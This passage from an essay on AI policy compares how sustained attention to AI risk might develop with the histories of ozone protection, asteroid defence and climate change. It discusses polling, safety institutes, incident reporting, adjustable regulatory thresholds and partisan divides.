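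An issue that lasts for 30 years has time to acquire offices, conferences, journals and reporting rules, which historians may then mistake for the reasons it lasted. A fairer test would list the dangers that were in the news in one year, such as 1990, record which features each had then, and see which features predicted attention in 2020. I don't know of anyone who has done this.

### What AI has and what it lacks

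AI already has several of these features. Pollsters repeat some questions, though irregularly. Stimson's method could combine their differently worded questions into a single index, as long as each pollster asks its own question at least twice. Since 2025 an international panel led by Yoshua Bengio has published a regular report on the safety of advanced AI, the closest equivalent to the expert reviews behind the ozone treaty. California and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents, and the United States and Britain have permanent institutes that test models. A professional community has also formed around the risk. Many of its members work for the companies that create the risk, so they are well informed but have something to lose if they speak out.

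AI has no rule that tightens when the evidence changes. Ministers and experts met regularly at the AI summits of 2023 to 2026, as they did at the ozone meetings, but they had no list of limits to adjust, so each host could choose a new subject. Unlike NASA, the institutes have no numerical target they must meet. If a law required the American centre to test 90% of all models above a certain level of capability before release, Congress could ask about its progress every year, even when no voter mentioned AI.

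AI companies also have no substitute to offer investors if they stop training more powerful models, whereas chemical companies that stopped making CFCs could sell another gas. Narrower systems, such as software that designs drugs but can't act on its own, might be a partial substitute. If such products became profitable, their makers might support limits on general systems, as chemical companies supported limits on HFCs. Firms that audit or insure AI companies would also gain from regulation, but they are small compared with the developers.

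People who live near data centres have the most immediate interest. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the centres' environmental impact, about as many as worried that much about climate change. Neighbours have good reason to keep paying attention, since a data centre may be there for decades. But, as with other concrete harms, a developer can satisfy them without making any AI model safer.

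The party divide over AI looks like the one over climate change at an early stage. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that rising temperatures were mainly due to human activity, a gap of 20 points. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, a gap of 62. The gap between liberals and conservatives on AI ending humanity was 17 points in September 2026. The survey questions differ, and AI need not follow the same path, especially while many Republicans still want a pause. If it does, concern about AI could stay high for decades on one side only, and campaigners would sustain awareness without winning lasting legislation. The experiment by Merkley and Stecula suggests that the politicians most willing to repeat the campaigners' message may put off the voters the campaigners still need.

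### Where fast progress breaks the comparison

CFCs are chemically the same today as in 1987, so negotiators could list them once and correct the numbers later. AI systems change within months, and a threshold based on computing power or a particular test may soon cover too many systems or miss the dangerous ones. Adjustable rules are therefore more valuable for AI than they were for ozone, but a review every four years would be far too slow. The European Union has anticipated part of the problem by letting the Commission update the threshold above which a model counts as posing systemic risk, so the whole law doesn't have to be passed again.

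AI risk is also harder to measure than asteroid risk. Once astronomers have worked out an asteroid's orbit, they can usually say where it will be for decades, so a survey gets closer to completion each year. A safety test applies to one model, perhaps with one set of tools, and the next release needs a new test. An AI institute with a fixed budget therefore falls behind if developers release models faster. Its funding would have to grow with the industry, for instance through a fee on each model it tests.

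The largest difference between AI and these other dangers may be the time available. NASA took 24 years to get from its first asteroid mandate to a successful deflection, and climate campaigners have had more than three decades to recover from their defeats. Anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years can't count on a second or third wave of concern to complete the work of the first. Features that last through the quiet periods between waves should matter more to someone who expects it in 50 years and can count on those later waves.

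Rapid progress also keeps AI in the news, an advantage asteroid defence never had. But the ozone and asteroid programmes could learn from small failures and correct them, whereas the most serious AI accident might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. If policymakers wait for evidence before tightening the rules, they may act too late to prevent such an accident.
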